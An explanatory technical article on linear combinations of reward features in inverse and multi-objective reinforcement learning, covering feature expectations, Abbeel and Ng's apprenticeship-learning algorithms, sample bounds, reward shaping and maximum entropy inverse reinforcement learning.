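# Linear combinations of reward features in inverse and multi-objective reinforcement learning

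## Reward features, weights and the rewards they span

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, a robot, sometimes a model of a person or an animal) learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. A reward function assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers very often write this function as a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities, such as speed, noise and collisions, which are called *reward features*. Once the features are fixed, the weights are enough to describe what an agent wants, so two agents that share an environment but want different things differ only in their weights.

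Inverse and multi-objective reinforcement learning both rely heavily on linear combinations of reward features. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses vector rewards, with one entry per objective, and looks for good policies before anyone has decided how to trade off the objectives. Researchers in the two fields ask nearly opposite questions but use the same algebra.

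### States, policies and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines one with a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

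A policy π specifies the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It is deterministic if the agent always takes the same action in a given state. A reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from following it.

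Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a mild liking for the middle lane. Both authors could drive, and neither believed he could write down with any confidence the weights that make up "driving well". They could list the things that mattered, though, and the linear form requires only that much in advance:

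r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The features φ₁ to φ_k are real-valued functions of the state s, and w is the vector of weights. Abbeel and Ng scale their features to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. Features can also depend on the action or the next state. Some papers call features "basis functions" or "cumulants". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) calls the weights an individual's "preferences".

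### What the linear form does and does not assume

The reward must be linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in the state, because a feature can be any function of the state, such as a 0-or-1 flag for a collision, the square of a distance, or the output of a neural network.

A driver who wants to go at 60 and dislikes deviations in proportion to their square has the reward −(v − 60)², where v is the speed. This expands to −v² + 120v − 3600, a weighted sum of the three features v², v and 1. A driver who prefers 50 has the reward −v² + 100v − 2500, which uses the same features with different weights. The *span* of a set of features is the set of all reward functions that weighted sums of those features can produce. The span of these three features contains every quadratic reward in v, but not the reward of a driver who is indifferent to speed up to the limit and strongly dislikes exceeding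 it. If the designer had supplied only the single feature (v − 60)², no weight could produce the reward of the driver who prefers 50 either.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that the linear form is "not restrictive", because one of the features can be the reward function itself, with weight 1 and the others at 0. The form therefore places no restriction on a single known reward. It becomes a real assumption when the features are few, are fixed before the reward is known, and have to serve many rewards. Abbeel and Ng's test grids, for example, have 128 by 128 cells, so specifying a reward separately for each cell takes 16,384 numbers. Because the reward is constant within blocks of 16 by 16 cells, 64 features, one per block, and 64 weights are enough to represent it.

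Barreto and colleagues focus on the family of tasks that arises when the features φ stay fixed and the weights w vary. For example, an animal's desire for water and food changes as it becomes thirsty or hungry, even though its environment stays the same. A factory makes the same goods on the same production line while their prices change, and each new price list is a new w.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore treat only the direction of the weight vector w as meaningful, which leaves n − 1 numbers to determine for n features.

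### The value of a policy is w·μ

The main convenience of the form follows from putting it into the definition of value. Write E for the expectation over everything that can happen when an agent follows π, and let the sums run over all time steps t from 0 onwards:

value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The last line follows because w is constant and can be moved outside the sum and the expectation. The expression left inside is μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, which gives the expected discounted total of each feature. It is a list of k numbers, and no weight appears in it.

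Measuring a policy's k feature totals once is enough to score it under every reward in the span, including rewards proposed after the measurement. Each score takes k multiplications and a sum. Two policies with the same totals are equally good under every reward in the span, even if they behave differently step by step.

*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses the linearity of values in rewards to reduce computation. An agent searches an environment with two rewarding sites, one worth R₀ and the other R_d. For a fixed policy, finding the values means solving a system of linear equations. Since the reward is R₀ times the first site's indicator plus R_d times the second's, the system can be solved once for each indicator, and the two solutions scaled and added to give the payoff for any pair of rewards. A 100 by 100 grid of reward values then takes two solves instead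 of one for each of its 10,000 pairs.

The same calculation can start from a particular state and first action instead of averaging over starting points. Barreto and colleagues call the resulting vector the *successor features* of that state and action, written ψ. The value of taking that action and then following π is w·ψ.

The vector μ(π) depends on the policy, the starting distribution, the environment's dynamics and the discount factor, so a change in any of these requires a new μ. Knowing μ for some policies is also not enough to identify the best policy for a new w, because that policy may be one whose μ is still unknown.

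If the true reward lies slightly outside the span, the resulting error in value is small. If the reward equals w·φ plus an error of at most 0.01 in magnitude, then w·μ differs from the true value by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9. Abbeel and Ng report a matching guarantee that the shortfall of their method for learning from an expert grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the reward. These guarantees are reassuring only when the reward error is small, and omitting a feature that matters a great deal makes it large.

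Linearity also lets any standard algorithm search for the best policy, because the sum w·φ is itself a single reward, collected step by step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) contrasts this with goals that are nonlinear in the feature totals. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. If an agent's goal is to make the smaller of two feature totals as large as possible, the right next action depends on how much of each feature the agent has already collected, and the value no longer splits in this way. The features themselves can still be nonlinear functions of the state. The restriction applies only to how their totals are combined, and it matters wherever fairness between objectives is at stake.

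### Three routes

A driver can take one of three routes, with these feature totals for (speed, quiet): route A gives (10, 2), route B gives (7, 7), and route C gives (2, 10). Let the weight on speed be w and the weight on quiet 1 − w. The values are then

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

C: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

B beats A when 7 > 2 + 8w, which means w < 0.625, and it beats C when 7 > 10 − 8w, which means w > 0.375. So B is best when w is between 0.375 and 0.625, A is best above that range, and C is best below it.

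| Weight on speed | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7 | 8.4 | C |
| 0.375 | 5 | 7 | 7 | B and C tie |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | B |
| 0.625 | 7 | 7 | 5 | A and B tie |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | 3.6 | A |

The weight w varies continuously, but the best route changes at only two values of w. This simplifies planning, because three routes are enough for any driver with a reward of this kind. But it limits how precisely we can infer w from a driver's route, since a driver who takes B reveals only that w lies between 0.375 and 0.625.

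The effect of the weights also depends on the features' units. If quiet is measured on a scale ten times finer, the totals become (10, 20), (7, 70) and (2, 100). A driver with equal weights now prefers C, with a value of 51 against 38.5 for B, although neither the routes nor the driver's tastes have changed. B does not overtake C until the weight on speed passes 0.857. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective with a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. A weight is a rate of exchange between two features in their particular units, so the weight on quiet reveals little about how much somebody cares about quiet unless one also knows how much quiet varies between the options.

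### Coin flips and convexity

On a plot with speed on one axis and quiet on the other, the three routes are three separate dots. Any finite decision process also gives a finite number of separate dots if the agent uses only deterministic policies that pick the same action at every visit to a state. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, so the plot has at most 1,024 dots.

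An agent can reach feature expectations between those of two policies by choosing between the policies at random. Abbeel and Ng describe the simplest way to do this. Before starting, the agent flips a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then follows policy π₁ for the whole run if it lands heads and π₂ if it lands tails. The feature expectations of this mixture are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the straight line between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). A fair coin between routes A and C gives (6, 6), and as λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's feature expectations cover the whole segment from C to A. Mixing more policies fills in everything between them, so the attainable feature expectations form a *convex* set, one that contains the full segment between any two of its points. Mixing at most k + 1 of the policies in any mixture is enough to reproduce its k feature expectations.

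The agent flips this coin once, at the start. Flipping at every step also gives a random policy, but it mixes the two policies' results in different proportions. Luo and Pappas show how to correct for this when rewards are averaged over the long run instead of discounted and summed, and the two deterministic policies differ in a single state. To get the midpoint of the two policies' averages, the agent must account for how often each policy returns it to that state. If the first policy does so twice as often as the second, the agent must follow the first with probability two thirds on each visit. With the right probabilities, flipping at every step can achieve everything a single flip can. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discounted totals in finite processes where every state has some chance of being the starting state. There, the attainable totals form a convex polytope,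 a solid with flat faces, with deterministic policies at its corners.

A weighted sum over such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, possibly at several corners at once. Some deterministic policy is therefore among the best for any weights, so an agent with a linear reward never needs to randomize. For example, the fair mixture of A and C is worth 6 at every w, and some pure route is always worth more. Mixtures are useful for matching a particular point, such as the feature totals of a human driver whose habits fall between two pure policies. They also change which options are worth keeping. Suppose a fourth route has totals (8, 5). None of the three routes is at least as good on both features, but choosing A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise gives (8, 5.33), which is just as fast and a little quieter, and no weights make the fourth route the best.

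The pair (6, 6) is an average over many trips. On any given morning the driver gets (10, 2) or (2, 10). That difference does not matter, by construction, to an agent whose reward is linear, but it might matter a good deal to a passenger.

### Why Ng and Russell chose linear rewards

The linear form appeared early in inverse reinforcement learning, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The paper begins with small worlds where the reward is a table with one entry per state. An observed policy is optimal for a given table if, in every state, the action it prescribes leads to at least as much value as any other action. These conditions are linear inequalities in the table's entries, so linear programming, a fast standard technique, can find a table that satisfies them.

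In a large or continuous world, a computer cannot directly search through all possible reward functions. Ng and Russell therefore restricted the search to weighted sums of fixed basis functions. Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this choice was attractive. For a fixed policy, the value is also linear in the weights, because it is the weighted sum of the values the policy would have if each feature in turn were the only reward. The optimality conditions therefore stay linear in the weights, and linear programming still works.

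Each state has its own set of conditions, so a world with infinitely many states has infinitely many conditions. Ng and Russell therefore checked a large sample of states. The true reward might also lie outside the span, and then requiring every condition to hold could rule out all the useful answers, so they turned the conditions into penalties. The program adds up the margins by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, and counts negative margins double.

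A quarter of a century later, Shi and Knox defend linear rewards in their own design method. They summarise the old case in similar terms, writing that linearity was necessary for computation and generally sufficient, because the basis functions could represent the nonlinearity. They also give their own reasons, including that people can read a list of weights and that the geometry of their fitting procedure only makes sense for a linear reward.

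This was an argument about what a computer could solve, not a claim that human goals are weighted sums. Its weak spot is the clause about basis functions, which leaves the hard part of the problem to whoever picks them. The computational reason has also lost some of its force, since engineers now routinely fit rewards with large neural networks, but the linear form is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which concerns very large populations of interacting agents, models the unknown reward as a weighted sum of k features. These features may depend on the distribution of the whole population as well as on the single agent's state and action.

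### Two uses of the same form

In inverse reinforcement learning, the features and an expert's behaviour are known, and the task is to find weights w under which that behaviour is optimal. Many choices of w usually qualify. Setting every weight to zero always works, but it is useless because every policy is then optimal.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the features are the objectives, and combining them into one number by a weighted sum is called *linear scalarisation*. Here w is not fixed, either because the user has yet to choose it or because there are many users. The aim is to find a set of policies that contains a best one for every w. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines such a set as a *convex coverage set*, and in the driving example routes A, B and C form one. According to the survey, the set is also useful when several agents must act together.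 Their weights may all differ, but the set contains an optimal policy for each agent, which gives them a starting point for finding a compromise. The survey considers linear weights most natural when each objective is a resource traded on an open market, because prices can then serve as the weights.

Shah and colleagues describe inverse and multi-objective reinforcement learning in one notation. Their experts share the features φ, but each expert k has its own weight vector w_k. In their simulated grid, one expert likes to walk on grass and another on rock, and the learner receives their paths mixed together without being told who walked which. The problem is inverse because the learner must infer the weights from behaviour, and multi-objective because no single w fits every expert.

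Weights can also be estimated by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual statistical model for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It sets the probability that someone prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), a logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling all the weights makes the predicted choices more consistent without changing which outcome is favoured. With a linear reward the difference is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The model assumes that every answer reflects the same scalar reward and that it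 doesn't matter who is answering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both among assumptions that real preference data often violate.

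## Five driving styles learned by matching feature totals

A competent driver can demonstrate good driving without being able to state the reward weights behind it, so Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which they call *apprenticeship learning*, learns from demonstrations. An engineer supplies the features φ, an expert demonstrates the task, and the method searches for a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward w*·φ, whose weights w* are unknown. Most earlier methods trained a program to copy the expert's action in each state, and one made a robot arm follow the expert's path. Following a recorded path is of little use on a highway because the traffic is different every time.

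The method uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over m demonstrations. The average depends only on the states the expert visited, so the engineer doesn't need to record the steering. Each demonstration has to end at some point, but discounting gives late steps little weight. With γ = 0.9, cutting a demonstration off after 22 steps changes each total by at most 1, out of a possible 10.

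### Why close totals are enough

Suppose the method finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Since the value of a policy is w·μ, the difference in value between π and the expert is w·(μ(π) − μ_E). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the length of one times the length of the other. So

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

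The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the length ‖w‖ is also at most 1. The values of the two policies therefore differ by at most the distance between their feature totals, whichever allowed weights the expert has. If the learner's totals are off by 0.3 on speed and 0.4 on quiet, that distance is 0.5, so the values differ by at most 0.5.

An engineer who only wants the car to drive like the expert therefore doesn't have to find w*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches feature matching for this reason, as a way around the problem that many rewards explain the same behaviour. The argument holds only if the expert's reward is a linear combination of the features, or close to one, but the expert doesn't have to be good at maximising that reward.

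### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding such a policy. Both assume that the engineer can already find the best policy for a known reward. The first, max-margin, works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
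4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It guesses a reward under which the expert does better than every policy found so far. Step 4 then finds the best policy for that reward. The limit on the length of w makes step 2 a quadratic program instead of the linear program that Ng and Russell had used. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group is the single point μ_E and the other is the list of policies.

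The three routes from the previous section, with (speed, quiet) totals of A (10, 2), B (7, 7) and C (2, 10), illustrate the algorithm. Suppose the expert takes the fourth route, (8, 5), which is not the best under any weights, and the algorithm starts from C. The weights that most favour the expert over C point from C to the expert, in the direction (6, −5), and the margin is 7.81. The best route for those weights is A. With A and C both on the list, the widest margin is 0.71, at equal weights, for which the best route is B. Once B is added, the expert's point lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so no weights favour the expert over all three and the margin is 0.

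The algorithm stops with a list of policies. For every allowed w, at least one policy on the list is within ε of the expert, but which one depends on w*, which is still unknown. The paper gives two ways to proceed. A person can look through the policies and choose one, and never has to examine more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, a second quadratic program can find the mixture of policies whose totals are closest to the expert's. In the example, the mixture takes A on 7 days in 16, B on 8 and C on 1, which averages exactly (8, 5).

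A car that ran on such a mixture might drive timidly on one trip and aggressively on the next. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* describes how to convert the mixture into a single policy that depends only on the current state and has the same feature expectations. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the mixture would there, with later visits discounted.

### The projection algorithm

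The second algorithm replaces the quadratic program with a short formula. It works from one running point, the feature expectations of the mixture built so far, instead of the whole list. The weights for the next round are the expert's totals minus the running point. The algorithm finds the best policy for those weights, then moves the running point along the straight line to the new policy's point, stopping where it is closest to the expert's totals.

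On the three routes it also finds A first and then B. But after B the running point is still 0.59 from the expert, and after a third round, which returns A again, it is 0.51 away. Route C still makes up 24% of the mixture, when the right share is about 6%. C's share shrinks only as the running point moves towards the other routes.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised this procedure as the Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the set contains all attainable feature expectations, and the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations. Frank–Wolfe never has to list the set's corners, which can be enormously many. It needs only the best corner in a given direction, which ordinary reinforcement learning can find. Frank–Wolfe's "away steps" also address the lingering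 share of C by directly cutting the share of a bad policy. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

### Rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion for as long as the distance exceeds ε. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) notes that the Frank–Wolfe analysis removes the logarithm. Take k = 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. The distance starts at no more than 38.7, each round is certain to reduce it by only about 0.03%, and getting it down to 1 could take some 11,000 rounds. In the driving experiment the authors ran 30.

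The number of demonstrations has its own bound. For the learned policy to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With the same settings and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the logarithm of 600 is 6.4, which gives about 19,200 demonstrations. The driving experiment used a single two-minute demonstration. Cutting that drive into 22-step pieces would yield 54 short demonstrations, still about 350 times too few, and they would not be independent. With m = 1, the formula guarantees only a value within about 139 of the expert's, and all values here lie between −10 and 10. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the driving experiment, which the paper relies on to make its case.

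The bound on the number of demonstrations is so large because the proof has to cover every environment and every expert. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray when only the range of the data is known, to each feature separately, then allows for all 15 estimates being wrong at once. Half of ε goes to the algorithm's own error, which leaves each feature total an error of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. A real driver has habits that can make some features easier to estimate. For example, the car never left the road on the left in the five demonstrations, and a feature that hardly ever varies takes very few samples to estimate. A worst-case bound gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but the number needed in an easy case can be thousands of times smaller, and an engineer can't use the bound to determine whether a particular case is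 easy.

Some of the slack is in the proof itself. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, derive a sample bound for a related algorithm without the factor k in front, and they believe the same saving applies to the projection algorithm. Dropping that factor brings 19,200 down to about 1,280. (The theorem they print leaves only a third of ε for errors of this type, so at these settings it comes to about 11,500.)

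The bound is useful for showing how the need for data grows. It doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, an advantage that *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) singles out. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles m, and halving ε quadruples it.

### A grid with hidden rewards

The experiments with a known answer used the 128 by 128 grids of the previous section, with one feature for each of the 64 regions. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, so a typical grid had six or seven rewarding regions, and the authors discarded grids with fewer than two. The expert followed the optimal policy. When μ_E was known exactly, projection converged slightly faster than max-margin over 40 runs.

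The more informative test varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and compared feature matching with three kinds of direct imitation. The first copied the expert's action in any cell that appeared in the demonstrations and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two applied one rule to each region, using either the expert's most frequent action there or a random action drawn with the expert's frequencies. The region rules beat cell-by-cell copying when demonstrations were scarce, but never reached the expert's performance because one rule per region is too crude. Feature matching needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than any of the other methods. It needed even fewer when it was given the regions that carried rewards.

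At k = 64 and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations even when the allowed error is a tenth of the largest possible total, so the bound is as loose here as it was for driving. The comparison somewhat favors feature matching, which had a full model of how moves work, while the imitation methods had none. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, which they picked using the true reward, and a real user wouldn't have access to that reward. The features were also the same ones that generated the reward.

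Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, challenged that last advantage, arguing that the guarantee depends on the engineer knowing the right scale for each feature. If the engineer records quiet in units ten times too coarse, a gap of ε in the recorded totals is a gap of 10ε in the units that matter to the expert. On 10 by 10 grids with five features, they measured how far the learned policy's action probabilities differed from the expert's. Max-margin had a mean error of 0.047 with the original features. This rose to 0.070 when they mixed the features linearly, which leaves the true reward in the span, and to 0.247 when they added noise to the features. Their own method, which adjusts the weights until the resulting policy picks the expert's actions, had mean errors of 0.005, 0 and 0.016 in the same three cases. They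 found projection less reliable than max-margin.

The scaling argument is right and applies to any method that measures distance between feature totals. The experiment is weaker evidence, because Abbeel and Ng claimed only to match the totals, and two policies can take different actions and still produce the same totals.

### Two minutes of driving per style

In the driving simulator the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everyone else on a three-lane highway. It can steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a crash. Five features record where the car is: one for each lane and one for each side off the road. Ten more record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other, and a distance of zero is a collision. One of the authors drove for two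 minutes in each of five styles:

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars.
- *Right lane nasty*: drive off the road on the right, and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
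- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle and ignore all other cars.

For each style, the authors ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. They report that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic the style every time. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is videos and a table of feature totals. The authors also judged the likeness of the policies they had chosen.

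The printed totals for the demonstrations are all whole numbers of samples divided by 1,200, so they appear to be undiscounted shares of driving time. The nice demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane and never hit anyone. The learned policy also spent 60% of the time there and was in collision 0.01% of the time. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%, but their lane use matched less well, with the demonstrator in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learned policy 32%. In one of the two right-lane styles, the demonstrator spent 70.58% of the time on the road and 29.08% off it. In the other, these figures are exactly reversed, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two separate drives.

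The method succeeds by its own standard when it learns to hit cars, because it aims to match the expert's feature totals. But this also means that a poor expert produces an equally poor apprentice, a drawback that Syed and Schapire set out to remove. In a similar simulator, they had an expert drive slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions per second exactly, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove faster and had no collisions.

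It avoids them by assuming that the engineer knows the sign of every weight. The features are coded so that more is always better, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable non-negative weights. A policy with higher totals on every feature beats the expert whatever the weights are. All of the improvement depends on knowing the signs. If the engineer isn't sure of them and enters each feature alongside its negative, the guaranteed advantage drops to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. The algorithm could not have learned the nasty style, because collisions would have been coded as bad from the start.

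In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) also used a few demonstrated trajectories to infer the trade-offs between several costs for a robotic car navigating a parking lot.

### Reading the weights

For each driving style Abbeel and Ng also published the weights that had generated the chosen policy. They printed six of the fifteen.

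| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
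| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Many of these weights look right. The collision weight is −0.0767 for the nice driver and +0.2340 for the nasty one. For the driver who ignores other cars, it is 0.0094, which is tiny compared with that driver's weight of 0.8126 for staying in the middle lane. Only the direction of each row matters, so the figures don't mean that the nasty driver cares about collisions three times as much as the nice one.

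Some entries fit the instructions less well. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but its weights for the two lanes differ by only 0.0001. The right-lane nasty driver spends about 70% of the time off the road, yet its weight for the right lane is slightly higher than its weight for being off the road beside that lane. Its weights also reward collisions, which happen only on the road. The preference for leaving the road must come from the distance weights that the table omits.

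The authors state that their theory guarantees nothing about any weights the algorithm finds, although they think the values generally make intuitive sense. The reason lies in step 2, where both algorithms choose weights that point from the closest mixture found so far (in the projection version, the running point) towards the expert. A positive weight means the mixture has too little of a feature, and a negative weight means it has too much. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the five position totals add up to the same number for every policy, and the differences between two policies' totals must add up to zero. The five position weights in every row of the table also add up to zero, to within 0.0001, as expected if they come from such differences.

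So the weights depend on both what the expert wants and where the search has been. In the route example, starting the search from C gives first weights of (6, −5), as if the expert liked speed and disliked quiet. Starting it from A gives first weights of (−2, 3) for the same expert.

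## Taxi drivers' routes and what inferred weights mean

Abbeel and Ng could leave the expert's weights unknown because they only wanted a car that drove like the expert. Someone who wants to predict the same driver's routes in a new city, or how much delay the driver would accept for a quieter road, needs the weights, and behaviour alone doesn't determine them. All-zero weights fit any behaviour, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, and a driver who always takes route B in the three-route example could have any weight on speed from 0.375 to 0.625.

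### Shaping terms

A much larger family of changes also leaves the optimal policies alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and added to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Engineers use such *shaping* terms to guide a learning agent. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, for example, the agent earns something for progress long before it arrives. Over a whole run, the potentials cancel in pairs:

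[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the run starts, so it is the same for every policy. If an agent gets a bonus for each step towards the goal but no matching penalty for steps away, the bonuses don't cancel, and it could collect them forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of transition reward may change which policies are optimal.

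This freedom is convenient for an engineer designing a reward but a problem for anyone trying to infer one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains the problem for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In a given environment, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping term, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the reward can be any function of state and action, observing behaviour in a world with 1,000 states therefore leaves 1,000 numbers in the reward undetermined.

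Economists who study the same model fix these numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to single out one reward, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards that are sparse or built from few components. These choices don't affect predictions in the original environment, but they can in a new one, because a reward on states and actions incorporates the old environment's transition probabilities along with the potential.

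A linear reward with few features avoids most of this ambiguity, because a shaping term adds ambiguity only if it is a linear combination of the features. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator has such a term. The five position features always sum to 1, so adding 1 to all five of their weights adds 1 to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, this is the shaping term for a constant potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

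In a less obvious case, the features are metres climbed and metres descended, and there is no discounting. Climb minus descent is a shaping term whose potential is altitude, so it has the same total on every route between the same two places. A driver with weights of −3 on climbing and 0 on descending therefore ranks those routes exactly as a driver with weights of −2 and −1 does, and an observer who sees only the routes cannot tell whether the driver minds going downhill. If climbing were the only feature, this shaping term would lie outside the span and this ambiguity would disappear.

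### A probability for every route

Matching feature totals also leaves the behaviour ambiguous, because many different mixtures of policies have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by modelling the driver as noisy. When each action has a certain outcome, as on a road map, their model gives every path ζ the probability

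P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and an extra 1 of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely. If there are only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy. Any other would favour some paths over others in ways that matching those totals doesn't require.

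To fit the weights, the algorithm looks for the w that makes the observed paths most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change w, has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals under the current w

If drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. At the best fit, the model's predicted totals equal the drivers' totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. The result is a single stochastic policy instead of a list of policies to mix.

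A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm finds the expected totals in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to finish the trip from there. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The second pass starts at the origin and uses the turn probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. The sums can be infinite when paths may contain loops. If every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −1, each extra step triples the number of paths but divides each path's exp(reward) by only 2.72.

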